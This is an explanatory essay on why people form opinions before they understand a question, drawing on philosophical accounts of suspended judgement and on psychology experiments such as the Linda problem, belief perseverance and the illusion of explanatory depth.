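# Forming opinions before understanding: why it is hard to avoid, and how to hold back

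## What does it mean to have no opinion on a question?

People often settle on an answer to a complex question, such as what effects a drug has or whether a machine is safe, before they know enough to assess it. Psychologists study why this happens. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, argue about when it is a mistake and what a person should do instead. Much of that argument is about what it means to hold back, because "I have no opinion" can mean several things.

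Suppose a man reads in the news that a study has linked chocolate to cancer. He gives up chocolate and tells his sister to do the same. He is quite sure, though he couldn't tell her how many people the study followed or whether other studies found the opposite.

An opinion is a view that a particular answer to a question is right, held with at least moderate confidence. Philosophers express confidence in a claim as a number from 0 to 1, called a credence. A credence of 0.5 suits the claim that a fair coin will land heads. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that chocolate causes cancer has an opinion. If he had asked his doctor and accepted her answer because she is competent, without checking her reasons, he would have reached his opinion by deference. Epistemic restraint means holding back from forming, voicing or relying on an opinion that one's understanding does not support.

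### Four states that go by the same name

If the sister says she has no opinion about chocolate, she may never have thought about it. Most people are in this state on most questions, and it takes no effort. *Suspended Judgment*, by the philosopher Jane Friedman (2013), gives the example of whether Friedman's mother served on the jury in a bank robbery trial in late 1970. Until they read the example, readers believed neither that she did nor that she didn't, but it would be odd to say that they had suspended judgement.

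She may instead be undecided, having thought about the question without reaching an answer. One of Friedman's imagined readers begins to puzzle over the jury question, but the plumber calls him away and he forgets about it. He has considered the question but taken no stand on it, not even a neutral one. In *Committing to Indecision*, Verena Wagner (2024) defines indecision as having entertained a question with at least two answers still open and not having settled on any of them. Undecided people can know a fair amount. Someone who has ruled out Jupiter and Saturn as the smallest planet may still be undecided among the other six. They can also lean one way, since favouring an answer is not the same as deciding that it is true.

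Someone who suspends judgement has considered a question and deliberately decided to leave it unanswered for now. Wagner's example is a juror, Jane, who will hear four eyewitnesses. The first incriminates the defendant, and Jane starts to think him guilty. But she knows that an early verdict would bias how she hears the other three, so she commits to staying undecided until all of them have spoken. Wagner describes this commitment as a disposition to stop herself whenever she feels inclined to judge too soon. The commitment has to come before the judgement, because nobody can hold back a judgement they have already made.

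Finally, the sister may judge that the evidence is evenly balanced. This asks more of her than the other three positions, though it may sound the most modest. To say that the studies on chocolate cancel each other out, she needs to know roughly how many there are, how large they were and how well the researchers ran them. If nine large studies found no effect and one small study found harm, she is wrong. She has no opinion on whether chocolate causes cancer, but unlike someone who says "I haven't looked into it", she does have one on the state of the research, and it may be as hasty as her brother's.

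A 1982 example by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on theories of imprecise belief, shows the difference between judging that the odds are even and not knowing the odds. It involves three tennis matches. In the first, you know that the players are about equally good. In the second, you have never heard of either player. In the third, you have heard that one player is far better, but not which. If you had to name a credence that the player serving first will win, you would probably say 0.5 each time, but you have grounds for saying that the match will be close only in the first case.

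### Sceptics, inquirers and people who would rather not say

One of the earliest accounts of suspending judgment comes from the Pyrrhonists, a school of ancient Greek sceptics whose views Sextus Empiricus recorded in about the second century AD. Sextus divided philosophers by their view of the search for truth. The Dogmatists, among whom he counted the Stoics and the followers of Aristotle and Epicurus, thought they had found it. Some members of Plato's Academy said that nobody could. The Sceptics, his own school, "are still investigating", in the translation quoted in Friedman's *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017). They differ from the Academics because the claim that nobody can know the truth needs support, as does the claim that the evidence is balanced. When a conclusion tempted the Pyrrhonists, they had ways to hold back, such as arguing for the opposite side or recalling that experts disagreed.

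Friedman argues that a person suspends judgement on a question if and only if that person is inquiring into it. Inquiring here is a state of mind close to curiosity, in which one wants the question answered and is alert to information that bears on it. It need not involve doing anything. Part of the argument concerns questions that turn out to be defective. Once you know that Thomas Jefferson never owned a Ferrari, it makes no sense to go on inquiring what colour it was, or to go on suspending judgement about the colour. The obvious objection is that someone can give up inquiring into a question and still suspend judgement on it. Friedman replies that a detective who has run out of leads can reasonably stay curious about how the thief got out of the building, and that people with no interest at all in a question have usually not suspended judgement on it.

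Matthew McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, thinks philosophers have been using one label for several things. On his account, suspending judgement means postponing it until a later time or until some condition holds. Refraining means deliberately not making a judgement, whether or not one plans to return to the question. Agnosticism is confidence too high for disbelief and too low for belief. Inquiry is the aim of finding out.

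His evidence is that a reason for one of these can be no reason for another. Suppose it is midnight, you are tired, and you must choose between two insurance plans by tomorrow evening. You will think better in the morning, which is a reason to put off judging but not a reason to be 50% confident that the first plan is better. Or suppose that the only document that bears on whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture is about to be destroyed. There is no point in waiting, because you will never be better placed to judge, but the document may support only about 50% confidence that the leader did. And a person who knows they have a bias they will never overcome has a reason to refrain from judging but no reason to inquire.

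McGrath's scheme is more useful than Friedman's for understanding hasty opinions. Most people will never study monetary policy and do not want to. On Friedman's account, it is doubtful that they can suspend judgement about interest rates. On McGrath's, they can still refrain from judgement, and holding back an opinion often means doing just that. But people sometimes refrain for bad reasons. McGrath mentions a politician who suspends judgement on climate change to avoid pressure to act against donors' wishes, and such cases help explain why people distrust those who stay neutral.

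### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who model belief as credences that obey the rules of probability, object that anyone who understands a claim and thinks about it has some credence in it, so there is no neutral position. Richard Chappell (2015), in *Judgmentalism vs Non-commitalism*, defends a view of this sort under the slogan "Use your best judgment, don't suspend it!" He thinks it better to make a tentative judgement and change it later than to withhold judgement out of caution, and he asks sceptics who call his credence unjustified which credence would be better.

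A commenter on Chappell's post argues that you can assign probabilities even to positions you don't understand, because probability exists precisely to handle lack of knowledge. In the commenter's example, a great but incomprehensible philosopher tells you that there are three rival positions, and you take away only their names, A, B and C. You can still give each a credence of 1/3. If you gather that two of them are closely related and the third is separate, you might switch to 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

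The example also shows what bothers the other side. The loner's credence rose from 1/3 to 1/2 because of how you grouped the names, although you learned nothing about whether it was true. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) asks why your credence that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080 should be 0.75 rather than 0.75001. Defenders of imprecise credences answer that evidence often does not single out a number, and that a person's state of belief should then be represented by a set of probability functions. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee in which each member has an exact credence but the committee as a whole may have none. The philosopher Isaac Levi, an early defender of the idea, insisted that declining to give a number can come from a "very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary, rather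 than from muddle.

The two models respond differently to new evidence. Suppose a weak new study finds a result that is 1.1 times as likely if chocolate causes cancer as if it doesn't. Someone with an exact credence of 0.5 would move to about 0.52 and would now lean towards "yes". If the sister's committee ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, each member updates and the range moves to about 0.32 to 0.72, so she still cannot say which answer is more likely. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Should you go with your best guess?*, treats this insensitivity to small additions as a hallmark of having no determinate view.

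People's choices give some support to the imprecise model. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue. When they are then asked to choose between betting on "not blue" and "not red", many of the same people pick "not red", which wins on exactly sixty marbles. The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of credences fits both. Researchers disagree about how common the pattern is, and some economists think it arises because people suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the odds.

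If a single probability such as 0.75 is arbitrary, so are the endpoints of a range such as 0.3 to 0.7. DiGiovanni admits this but answers that a range is at least less arbitrary. In a later post, *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell objects that not knowing how to pick a number does not show that no number is warranted, though neither side's argument is conclusive.

You can have no opinion whichever side is right. A rough credence means your mind isn't blank on the question, but an opinion takes at least moderate confidence that one answer is right, and a credence of 0.52, or anything from 0.3 to 0.7, falls short of that. The sister can say "maybe slightly more likely than not, if you force me" and still have no opinion about chocolate. Likewise, if you give the incomprehensible philosopher's three positions 1/3 each, you are fairly confident that A is false, but you have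 no view on which of the three is true. Chappell himself allows that suspending judgement is often a reasonable policy for people with limited minds, and he sees no obvious reason for someone without a clue to pick an arbitrary credence instead.

### Can people choose what they believe?

If restraint means not forming certain opinions, it matters whether people have any control over the opinions they form. McGrath thinks they have more control over holding back a belief than over forming one. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Robert Audi, who compares this to the way people can sometimes suppress a sneeze but cannot sneeze at will. It sounds natural for a juror to decide not to form a belief yet about whether the defendant was at the scene, but very strange for a juror to decide to start believing that he was. McGrath also thinks he could suspend judgement for $1,000, at least on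 the right sort of question. Few people could come to believe for $1,000 that the moon is hollow.

Even the power to suppress a judgement is mostly indirect. McGrath separates judging, the activity of working through a question, from the judgement reached at the end. People usually avoid reaching a judgement by giving up on the question when they see that their evidence is thin. McGrath says he doesn't know whether anyone can block a judgement directly, just by deciding to.

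The man who gave up chocolate probably could not have read that news story and chosen not to be swayed by it. He had more control over his actions. He could have read a review of the research instead of one headline, asked how large the study was, or waited to tell his sister until he knew more.

He could also have believed the story and declined to rely on it. Wagner describes a lay judge who hears a recording that contradicts the defendant's testimony, then learns that it was obtained illegally. The judge still believes what is on the tape, and has no reason to stop believing it, but works out the verdict as if undecided about whether it is true. Wagner calls this hypothetical suspension and thinks people can do it at will. It has limits outside the courtroom because, as William James argued, some choices cannot wait for better evidence. But people who cannot help believing something can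 often still decide how much to rely on it.

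## Why does the mind answer before it understands the question?

The man who gave up chocolate probably had an answer by the end of the headline, before he thought to ask how large the study was. Psychologists have several explanations for this speed. They disagree most about whether people can understand a claim without believing it at first. They have also tested how easily people change an early answer when they learn more, which matters because a hasty answer does little harm if people readily correct it.

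### Answering an easier question

When a question is hard, people often answer a related, easier one without noticing. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002).

Suppose a water company tells customers it has found two micrograms of an industrial solvent in each litre of tap water, and a neighbour asks one customer whether that is dangerous. To work it out, she would need to know at what dose the solvent begins to harm people, how much water she drinks and how long the solvent has been there. She knows none of this, but the words "solvent" and "drinking water" together alarm her at once. She can easily tell how alarmed she is, so she judges the danger by that and answers "very dangerous". Because the answer is relevant to the question and came easily, she sees no reason to check it.

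She was reacting mostly to the word "solvent". She would have been about as alarmed, and said much the same thing, if the company had found two thousand micrograms or a hundredth of a microgram, even though the danger depends on the dose.

*Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman's Nobel lecture (2002), describes research by Paul Slovic and colleagues, who think people use their likes and dislikes to judge safe concentrations of chemicals, the costs and benefits of technologies and the economic prospects of industries. Kahneman thinks people don't notice that they have answered an easier question because a quick impression arrives without any sign that it could have been different. An ambiguous shape can look like a letter in a row of letters and a number in a row of numbers, and people who see only one of the rows aren't aware of a second reading. Doubt takes effort because it requires holding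 two incompatible answers in mind.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which one group answers the hard question and another answers the easy one. In 1973 Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a sketch of an invented graduate student, Tom W., who was clever and tidy, wrote dull prose, had flashes of science-fiction imagination and took little interest in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying each. The second group were psychology graduate students, who knew that the sketch was based on personality tests of doubtful validity that Tom had taken at school.

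With evidence that poor, the best guide to Tom's field is how many students each field has. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the less popular fields, so a sensible ranking by likelihood would have been roughly the reverse of the ranking by resemblance. Instead, the average rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. The graduate students had judged how closely Tom resembled the students in each field and reported that as likelihood.

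Another of their characters, Linda, was a bright philosophy graduate who had cared about social justice as a student. When participants ranked statements about her by likelihood, 89% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". The first can't be more likely than the second, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When other participants ranked the statements by how well they fitted Linda, 85% gave the same order, which makes sense for that question.

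Kahneman thinks that participants who are asked a question about which statement is more likely "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one", about which is more fitting. He doubts that educated people confuse the two ideas. A simpler version of the problem supports this reading. When participants had only the two statements about bank tellers to compare, people with statistical training made far fewer mistakes, while those without it still got it wrong. The trained participants already knew the rule but needed a strong cue to think of it.

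People also let quick answers stand even when checking would take seconds. Frederick told students that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, then asked for the price of the ball. Almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 by itself. The right answer is 5 cents. Half of 93 Princeton students got it wrong, as did 56% of 293 students at Michigan. The woman with solvent in her water is even less likely to catch a mistake, because she has nothing to check her answer against. According to Kahneman, people who do catch a mistake usually correct it too little, because they start from the first impression and adjust away from it.

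Some examples of substitution have stronger evidence than others. Kahneman describes a 1988 study in which students rated their happiness with life in general and reported how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first, as if students had used their love lives to judge their whole lives. But in a 2005 meta-analysis, Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi found that question order usually makes only a small difference to how people rate their lives. The Tom W. and Linda results are much stronger, but participants had to rank every option, so the results show more about how people answer a hard question when a researcher wants an answer than about how often they would offer one unasked.

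### Taking half the story for the whole

People may still feel unsure of an answer that came to them easily, depending partly on whether they think they have enough information. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, propose that people usually assume they have enough, because they rarely stop to ask what they might be missing. Their example is a driver who honks at a car that won't move off from a stop sign, then sees a mother pushing a stroller across the road in front of it. The honking driver agrees with the other driver that nobody should run over a pedestrian, but hadn't been able to see her.

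They tested the idea on 1,261 people in the United States, who read an article about a school whose local water supply was drying up. The school could stay put and hope for rain or merge with another school, and either choice carried risks. The 252 people in the control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral piece of information. Another 503 people read only the neutral piece and the arguments for merging, and 506 read only the neutral piece and the arguments for staying separate. Nobody in the last two groups knew that anything was missing.

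The people with half the arguments rated their information as highly as the control group rated theirs. The rating combined quantity, relevance, importance and trustworthiness, and the average difference between the groups was 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The people with half the arguments also felt just as able to make a good decision, with average ratings of 0.80 and 0.81, compared with 0.81 in the control group.

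But their recommendations were very different. In the control group 55% favoured merging, compared with about 88% of people who read only the case for it and about 23% of those who read only the case against. Each group expected most other people to agree with it. Confidence that their recommendation was the smartest one averaged 0.71 among people with half the arguments and 0.65 among people with all of them.

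The groups that knew less may have been surer because they had read a one-sided article, rather than because they knew less. Someone who has read three good arguments on each side has more reason to hesitate than someone who has read three on one side. The researchers would have needed a group that read a short but balanced article to separate these explanations. The predictions they registered in advance included the equal ratings of adequacy and the shift in recommendations, but the comparison of confidence was exploratory.

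One might object that the result is obvious, since the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had removed half the arguments. Gehlbach and colleagues accept this, and reply that people outside the laboratory are often in the same position. Nor did participants think they knew everything. Asked how much they understood of the key details, they gave an average of about two-thirds of the maximum. They also said they still had questions, and most were curious to read more. They were aware of gaps in their knowledge but did not suspect that the gaps could reverse their recommendation. (This is a separate mistake from the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that one can explain how something works in more detail than one can.)

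Half of the people who had read a one-sided article then read a second article with the missing arguments and made their recommendation again. The results did not support Gehlbach and colleagues' prediction that these people would keep their first view. Most did, but about a third switched, and the groups' combined final recommendations were close to the control group's, with 52% in favour of merging. Their average confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

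### Does understanding a claim mean accepting it?

Some psychologists doubt that people can easily ignore a statement they know is false, because they think people accept every statement at the moment they understand it. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, traced the disagreement over this view to two seventeenth-century philosophers. Descartes held that people first grasp an idea and then decide whether to accept it, while Spinoza held that grasping an idea already involves accepting it and that rejecting it takes a further step.

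Gilbert and colleagues compare Spinoza's view to a library where staff put a sticker on every novel and leave non-fiction bare. A new novel shelved before it gets its sticker looks like non-fiction. So if Spinoza was right, distracting people just after they learn that a statement is false should make them remember it as true, and distracting them just after they learn that a statement is true should not change how they remember it.

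In their best-known experiment, 35 students at the University of Texas thought they were learning words of the Hopi language. They read made-up sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", most of them followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after that word, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. Later they were asked which sentences were true. When they had not been interrupted, they correctly judged 55% of the true sentences and 55% of the false ones. When they had been, they correctly judged 58% of the true sentences but only 35% of the false ones.

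The researchers found the same pattern when 20 women watched videos of smiling men and learned which smiles were sincere. Interrupting the women cut the share of insincere smiles they remembered correctly from 65% to 35%. Learning that a smile was insincere before seeing it, rather than after, made no difference, so a warning did not help the women start out sceptical.

*You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) tested decisions as well as memory. Participants acted as judges and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other milder. Some participants also had to watch a stream of digits for the number 5. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, a website that hosts Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning, these distracted participants gave average sentences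 of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 5.83 years when they made it look milder. The others averaged 7.03 and 6.03 years.

The memory results have a weakness because people who forget a label will guess. Suppose that students normally remember 40% of the labels, and that the tone cuts this to 10%, for "true" and "false" alike. If they guess "true" nine times out of ten when they forget, their score on true sentences would fall only from 94% to 91%, but their score on false sentences would fall from 46% to 19%. These scores would seem to fit Spinoza's account, even though the students had remembered both kinds of label equally well.

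Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated this. They included new sentences in the test, and when students mistook one of these for a sentence they had read before, they called it false more often than true (8% against 3%). The researchers reasoned that if people tended to guess "true", they would have done so here. But Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) point out in *The Power of the Truth Bias* that familiar statements tend to feel true, so people may guess "true" for sentences they recognise and "false" for new ones. Each student also had only two interrupted false sentences, so the 35% figure is based on about 70 answers.

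Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They showed 208 people 60 claims about invented brands, for example that a jam contained no additives. Most claims came with a badge that marked them as true or false, and the rest had none. One group saw mostly true claims and the other mostly false ones. In a later test of old and new claims, participants said which ones they had seen and what badge each had carried. From the answers, the researchers estimated how often people recognised a claim, how often they remembered its badge and which way they guessed when they had forgotten.

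If people mark only false statements in memory, as Spinoza's view implies, they should remember "false" badges better than "true" ones. Nadarevic and Bell's participants remembered both about equally well. In the group that saw mostly true claims, the estimated chance of remembering the badge on a recognised claim was 0.62 for "true" and 0.66 for "false". In the group that saw mostly false claims, it was 0.61 and 0.57. These differences were small enough to be chance. Nadarevic and Bell did not interrupt anyone, but they cite several earlier studies that also allowed for guessing, and the results of those studies supported Descartes's view too.

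So the memory experiments no longer support the claim that people accept whatever they understand very well. The results on prison sentences are harder to dismiss, because guessing about labels does not affect how many years someone proposes. Pantazi and colleagues repeated that experiment with 74 students in Brussels, who heard one voice read the true statements and another read the false ones, which they were told came from unrelated cases. Students still judged a criminal more harshly when the false statements made his crime look worse, and the effect was about as large when they could pay full attention as when they also had to count verbs. A version in which 43 students read the reports aloud from a screen, much as in the original experiment, gave the same result. In *Is justice blind or myopic?* (2020), Pantazi, Klein and Kissine found that false statements also swayed professional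 judges.

These results contradict part of Gilbert's account, since false statements swayed people whether or not they were distracted. They also make the problem look more serious, because even attentive people could not put the false statements aside. They may not have believed the statements, though. Someone who hears that a robber threatened a child, and knows that he didn't, may still have the impression that he is brutal. They may rely on that impression when asked how long his prison sentence should be, much as the woman with solvent in her water relied on her alarm. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2014) defends the stronger view that people generally believe what others say even when they know it is false, just as they can be angry at a rock while knowing that it did nothing wrong.

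People can form a hasty opinion by wrongly dismissing a sound medical study, as well as by believing a false claim. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 people, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. Some of them must have been too sceptical.

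### Wanting the question closed

Some people find an open question unpleasant and will take almost any firm answer over continued doubt. Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster call this the need for closure, and in *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996) they argue that it works in two stages. People first seize on the earliest information that could supply an answer. Once their tentative guess becomes a belief, they freeze on it and resist whatever might reopen the question.

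On this theory, the same pressure should make people easier to persuade before they have a view and harder to persuade afterwards. Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem tested this in 1993 by having people discuss a legal case with a partner. Only some had first read a legal analysis that let them form an opinion. To make thinking more tiring, and so raise the need for closure, the researchers ran a noisy printer during some of the discussions. With the printer running, people who had read the analysis were harder to persuade, while those who had not were easier to persuade.

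Tiredness and time pressure have similar effects. In 1983 Kruglanski and Tallie Freund found that people in a hurry gave more weight to what they learned first about a person. This effect was weaker when they expected to have to justify their judgement. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that anxious patients who look up their symptoms online and cannot assess what they find may be especially prone to settling on an answer quickly.

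Webster and Kruglanski also wrote a 42-item questionnaire to measure how strongly a person generally wants closure. Its items cover, for instance, whether the person dislikes questions that have many possible answers. Steven Neuberg and colleagues argued in 1997 that the questionnaire mixes traits that do not belong together, such as decisiveness and a liking for order, and does not measure seizing and freezing separately. The case for two stages therefore rests mainly on experiments like the one with the printer, and many of these were small.

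If Kruglanski and Webster are right, telling people that they lack the knowledge to judge may not be enough to stop them. Suspending judgement means putting up with an open question, possibly for years, which is hard for someone with a strong need for closure.

### Can people change an early answer?

Chappell's advice to make a tentative judgement and change it later assumes that people can still weigh later evidence fairly. The psychologist J. Edward Russo and colleagues have studied whether this is so. In their usual design, people choose between two unfamiliar options, such as two restaurants, and learn about them one feature at a time. After each feature, they rate on a nine-point scale how strongly it favours one restaurant or the other, and say which restaurant is ahead. A separate group rates the same features without having to choose, which shows the researchers how the features look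 to people with no favourite.

People choosing between restaurants tended to rate each new feature as more favourable to whichever one they were leaning towards, even though they had started with no preference. A small bias like this can add up. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 60% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the next five pieces of evidence are in fact neutral. If she treats each one as 1.2 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, her estimate will rise to about 79%, although she has learned nothing that bears on his guilt.

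Kurt Carlson and Russo tested this with mock jurors in 2001. Both students and people called for jury service bent new evidence towards the verdict they were leaning to, the prospective jurors about twice as much. In a 2006 experiment, Russo, Carlson and Margaret Meloy presented information about two restaurants, starting with the strongest point in favour of the one that was worse by the participants' own earlier ratings. This led many people to choose it. Wagner's juror Jane guards against this by committing herself to staying undecided until all four eyewitnesses have spoken.

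Other experiments test whether a belief survives after its evidence is discredited. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the genuine note in each pair. They told some participants that they had got 24 right and others that they had got only 10. Then they admitted that they had made up the scores before the test began. Participants told they had done well still rated their ability higher than those told they had done badly. In a follow-up, the researchers also explained how a false impression can outlast its evidence, and this largely removed the effect.

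Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1985) told participants before the test that their scores would be false, and the scores still influenced them. People who have just learned that an experimenter lied to them may reasonably doubt the next thing he says, but these participants had not been lied to. A warning in advance did not help in the study with smiling faces either.

A 1980 experiment by Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross suggests that explaining a belief helps it survive after the evidence for it is discredited. Participants read case histories of two firefighters, one who liked taking risks and one who was cautious. Some read that the risk-taker did well and the cautious one did badly, and others read the reverse. Some participants also explained in writing why risk-taking would make someone a better or worse firefighter. Even after the researchers revealed that they had made up both firefighters,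 participants tended to keep believing in the link they had read about.

It isn't obviously irrational to keep believing that bold firefighters do better after learning that the case histories were fake, because any good reason you thought of is still a good reason. But people in the other group thought of good reasons for the opposite conclusion. When either result is that easy to explain, having an explanation is weak evidence that the result is true.

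In the school experiment, many people did change their minds. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest their participants were easier to persuade because the school was invented, so they had no prior opinion about it. They contrast this with a 1979 study by Charles Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment read about one study that suggested it deterred murder and another that suggested it did not. Each side thought the study supporting its view was better, and by the participants' own account the two sides ended up further apart.

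Prior opinion cannot be the only difference, because people in Russo's experiments also began without one. How the new information arrived probably matters too. The school participants read the whole opposing case at once, in plain arguments that were hard to mistake for support of their own view. People choosing a restaurant saw one feature at a time, and many features are vague enough to read either way. The school participants were also not asked to explain why their first recommendation was right, while some participants in the firefighter study were. No single experiment has varied all of these conditions, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

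Even the school participants may not have fully let go of their first answer. Among those who read the second article, 64% of the people who had started with the case for merging and 68% of those who had started with the case against it kept their original recommendation. Only about half would have done so if they had chosen afresh at the control group's rate. Some of the difference may reflect preferences they would have had anyway, but some may be due to the influence of their first answer.

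They also had an advantage over the man who gave up chocolate, because a researcher gave them the missing arguments a few minutes later and asked them to decide again. The man has already told his sister that chocolate causes cancer, and has probably explained why. If a second study finds no link, he may never hear of it, and if he does, he will already have taken a side.

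## Why does a little knowledge feel like understanding?

The brother would probably say that he understands fairly well how chocolate causes cancer. If his sister asked him to explain it, he might say that the sugar feeds tumours, or that there must be something in the cocoa, and then run out of things to say. Psychologists have run many experiments like this, mostly by asking people to explain household objects, to learn why people think they understand more than they do. They have also tested whether people become less sure of their opinions when they discover that they understand less than they thought.

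### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 ordinary things, such as zippers and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7 from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. After rating all the items, they wrote out how four of them worked, with each step causing the next. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism. Finally, they read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

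People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain how something worked. The effect size in two of the original experiments was 0.49, which means the average rating after explaining was lower than roughly two-thirds of the ratings before it. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

People who try to explain a cylinder lock or a flush toilet may name only one or two correct parts, and often don't notice the gaps in their knowledge until they try, according to Keil (2010) in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, cite a study in which Rebecca Lawson asked people to add the pedals, the chain and the rest of the frame to a sketch of a bicycle. Many got it wrong, and some drew the chain around both wheels, which would stop the rider from steering.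 Rozenblit and Keil also tried warning participants about the later test, which made the drop smaller but did not remove it, according to a passage from their paper quoted on the blog Skeptophilia.

People overrate themselves in many ways, so Rozenblit and Keil checked whether the drop in self-ratings was specific to explanations. They ran similar tests on facts (such as capital cities), film plots, and procedures (such as how to cook pasta). The drop was much smaller for facts and plots, and there was none for procedures.

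A little knowledge probably feels like understanding partly because people rarely test their explanations, while they can quickly check whether they know a fact or a procedure. A woman can try to name the capital of Hungary, and she remembers cooking pasta last week, but she has probably never explained to anyone how a zipper works. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is finished. "The slider pushes the teeth together" sounds complete until someone asks why the teeth stay together afterwards.

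Keil thinks that people have a rough and useful grasp of what causes what, and that they mistake it for detailed knowledge. Someone may know that climate change makes certain disasters more likely without being able to say how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light. Rough knowledge is often enough. For example, a cyclist can spot a loose chain without understanding the whole bicycle. Scientists also depend on it. Keil notes that most researchers who use brain scanners know little about how the signals are processed and trust colleagues who understand it. They go wrong only if they forget that they are relying on someone else.

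It is less clear why people overrate themselves more on some topics than on others. Matthew Fisher and Keil found that graduates overrated their ability to explain topics from their own degree, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. Perhaps people overrate their knowledge of what they feel they ought to know. Gaviria and Corredor had found some support for this in earlier research. People overrated their understanding of inflation more than their understanding of the stock market, apparently because they thought it more desirable to understand inflation. But when they tested the idea again by asking 255 students about events from their country's history, how desirable the knowledge seemed had no direct effect on how much the students overrated themselves.

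### Did people misread the question?

People could take "How well do you understand how a ballpoint pen works?" to be a question about using a pen. If they rate themselves on that basis and then have to explain the ink and the spring, their ratings will fall even though they were right about what they knew. Zemla and Corral suggest that this would be attribute substitution.

*Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) tested this with 83 students at Binghamton University. Some rated their general understanding of a list of objects, as in the original study, while others rated how well they understood the objects' physical and mechanical workings. Everyone then explained how a zipper and a manual air pump work. Ratings fell much less in the second group, and for the pump that group no longer showed the illusion.

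Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also suspected that people know more than they manage to write down. They had some of the students compare each object with similar ones before explaining it, which often helps people notice how things work. But these students' explanations were still shallow, and their ratings fell further.

Zemla and Corral asked 329 students to rate how well they understood 41 devices, without having to explain any of them. One group saw a photograph of each device whole, and the other saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with its bonnet open or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the exposed ones, and every device except the spray bottle was rated higher when shown whole. The second group had, if anything, more information about how a stapler works, but seeing the parts reminded them of what they couldn't explain.

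Misreading the question can't fully explain the drop in ratings, though. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had read an example of a detailed mechanical explanation before they rated anything, so they had less reason to think the question was about use. Ratings also fell, although perhaps by less, for natural phenomena such as tides and earthquakes, which have no use to confuse with their mechanism. Confusing use with mechanism also causes hasty opinions. Someone who drives every day may feel that she knows how cars work, and rely on that feeling when she judges whether a new braking system is safe.

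Another problem with comparing ratings before and after is that people often rate themselves lower the second time, even if nothing has happened in between, so explaining might not cause all of the drop. To check for this, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, added a group that rated everything twice without explaining anything. They found that trying to explain does lower people's ratings, even for things they hadn't tried to explain. People who had tried to explain a zipper also said that they knew less about how snow forms.

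This makes the drop harder to interpret. Rozenblit and Keil's participants seemed to be discovering particular gaps in what they knew about zippers, but trying to explain a zipper wouldn't reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow. Explaining may instead make people feel less knowledgeable in general. That could be useful, because someone who would resent a challenge to their views on trade might not mind a question about zippers. In earlier research, the same laboratory showed people what professional economists or members of the public thought about an economic issue. People who had first tried to explain something, even how a helicopter takes off, changed their minds more in response to the economists' views than to the public's.

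### Explaining a policy

People vote on taxes, so overrating their understanding of taxes matters more than overrating their understanding of zippers. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax, a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions and a higher retirement age. Participants rated how well they understood the policies, explained how two of them would work and then rated their understanding of those two again. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale.

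Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured how far each person's position was from neutral, with a maximum distance of 3. Among people who stated their position both before and after explaining, the average distance fell from 1.41 to 1.28. Some participants might have toned down their answers out of embarrassment at a poor explanation, so another group stated their position only afterwards. That group's average was 1.19.

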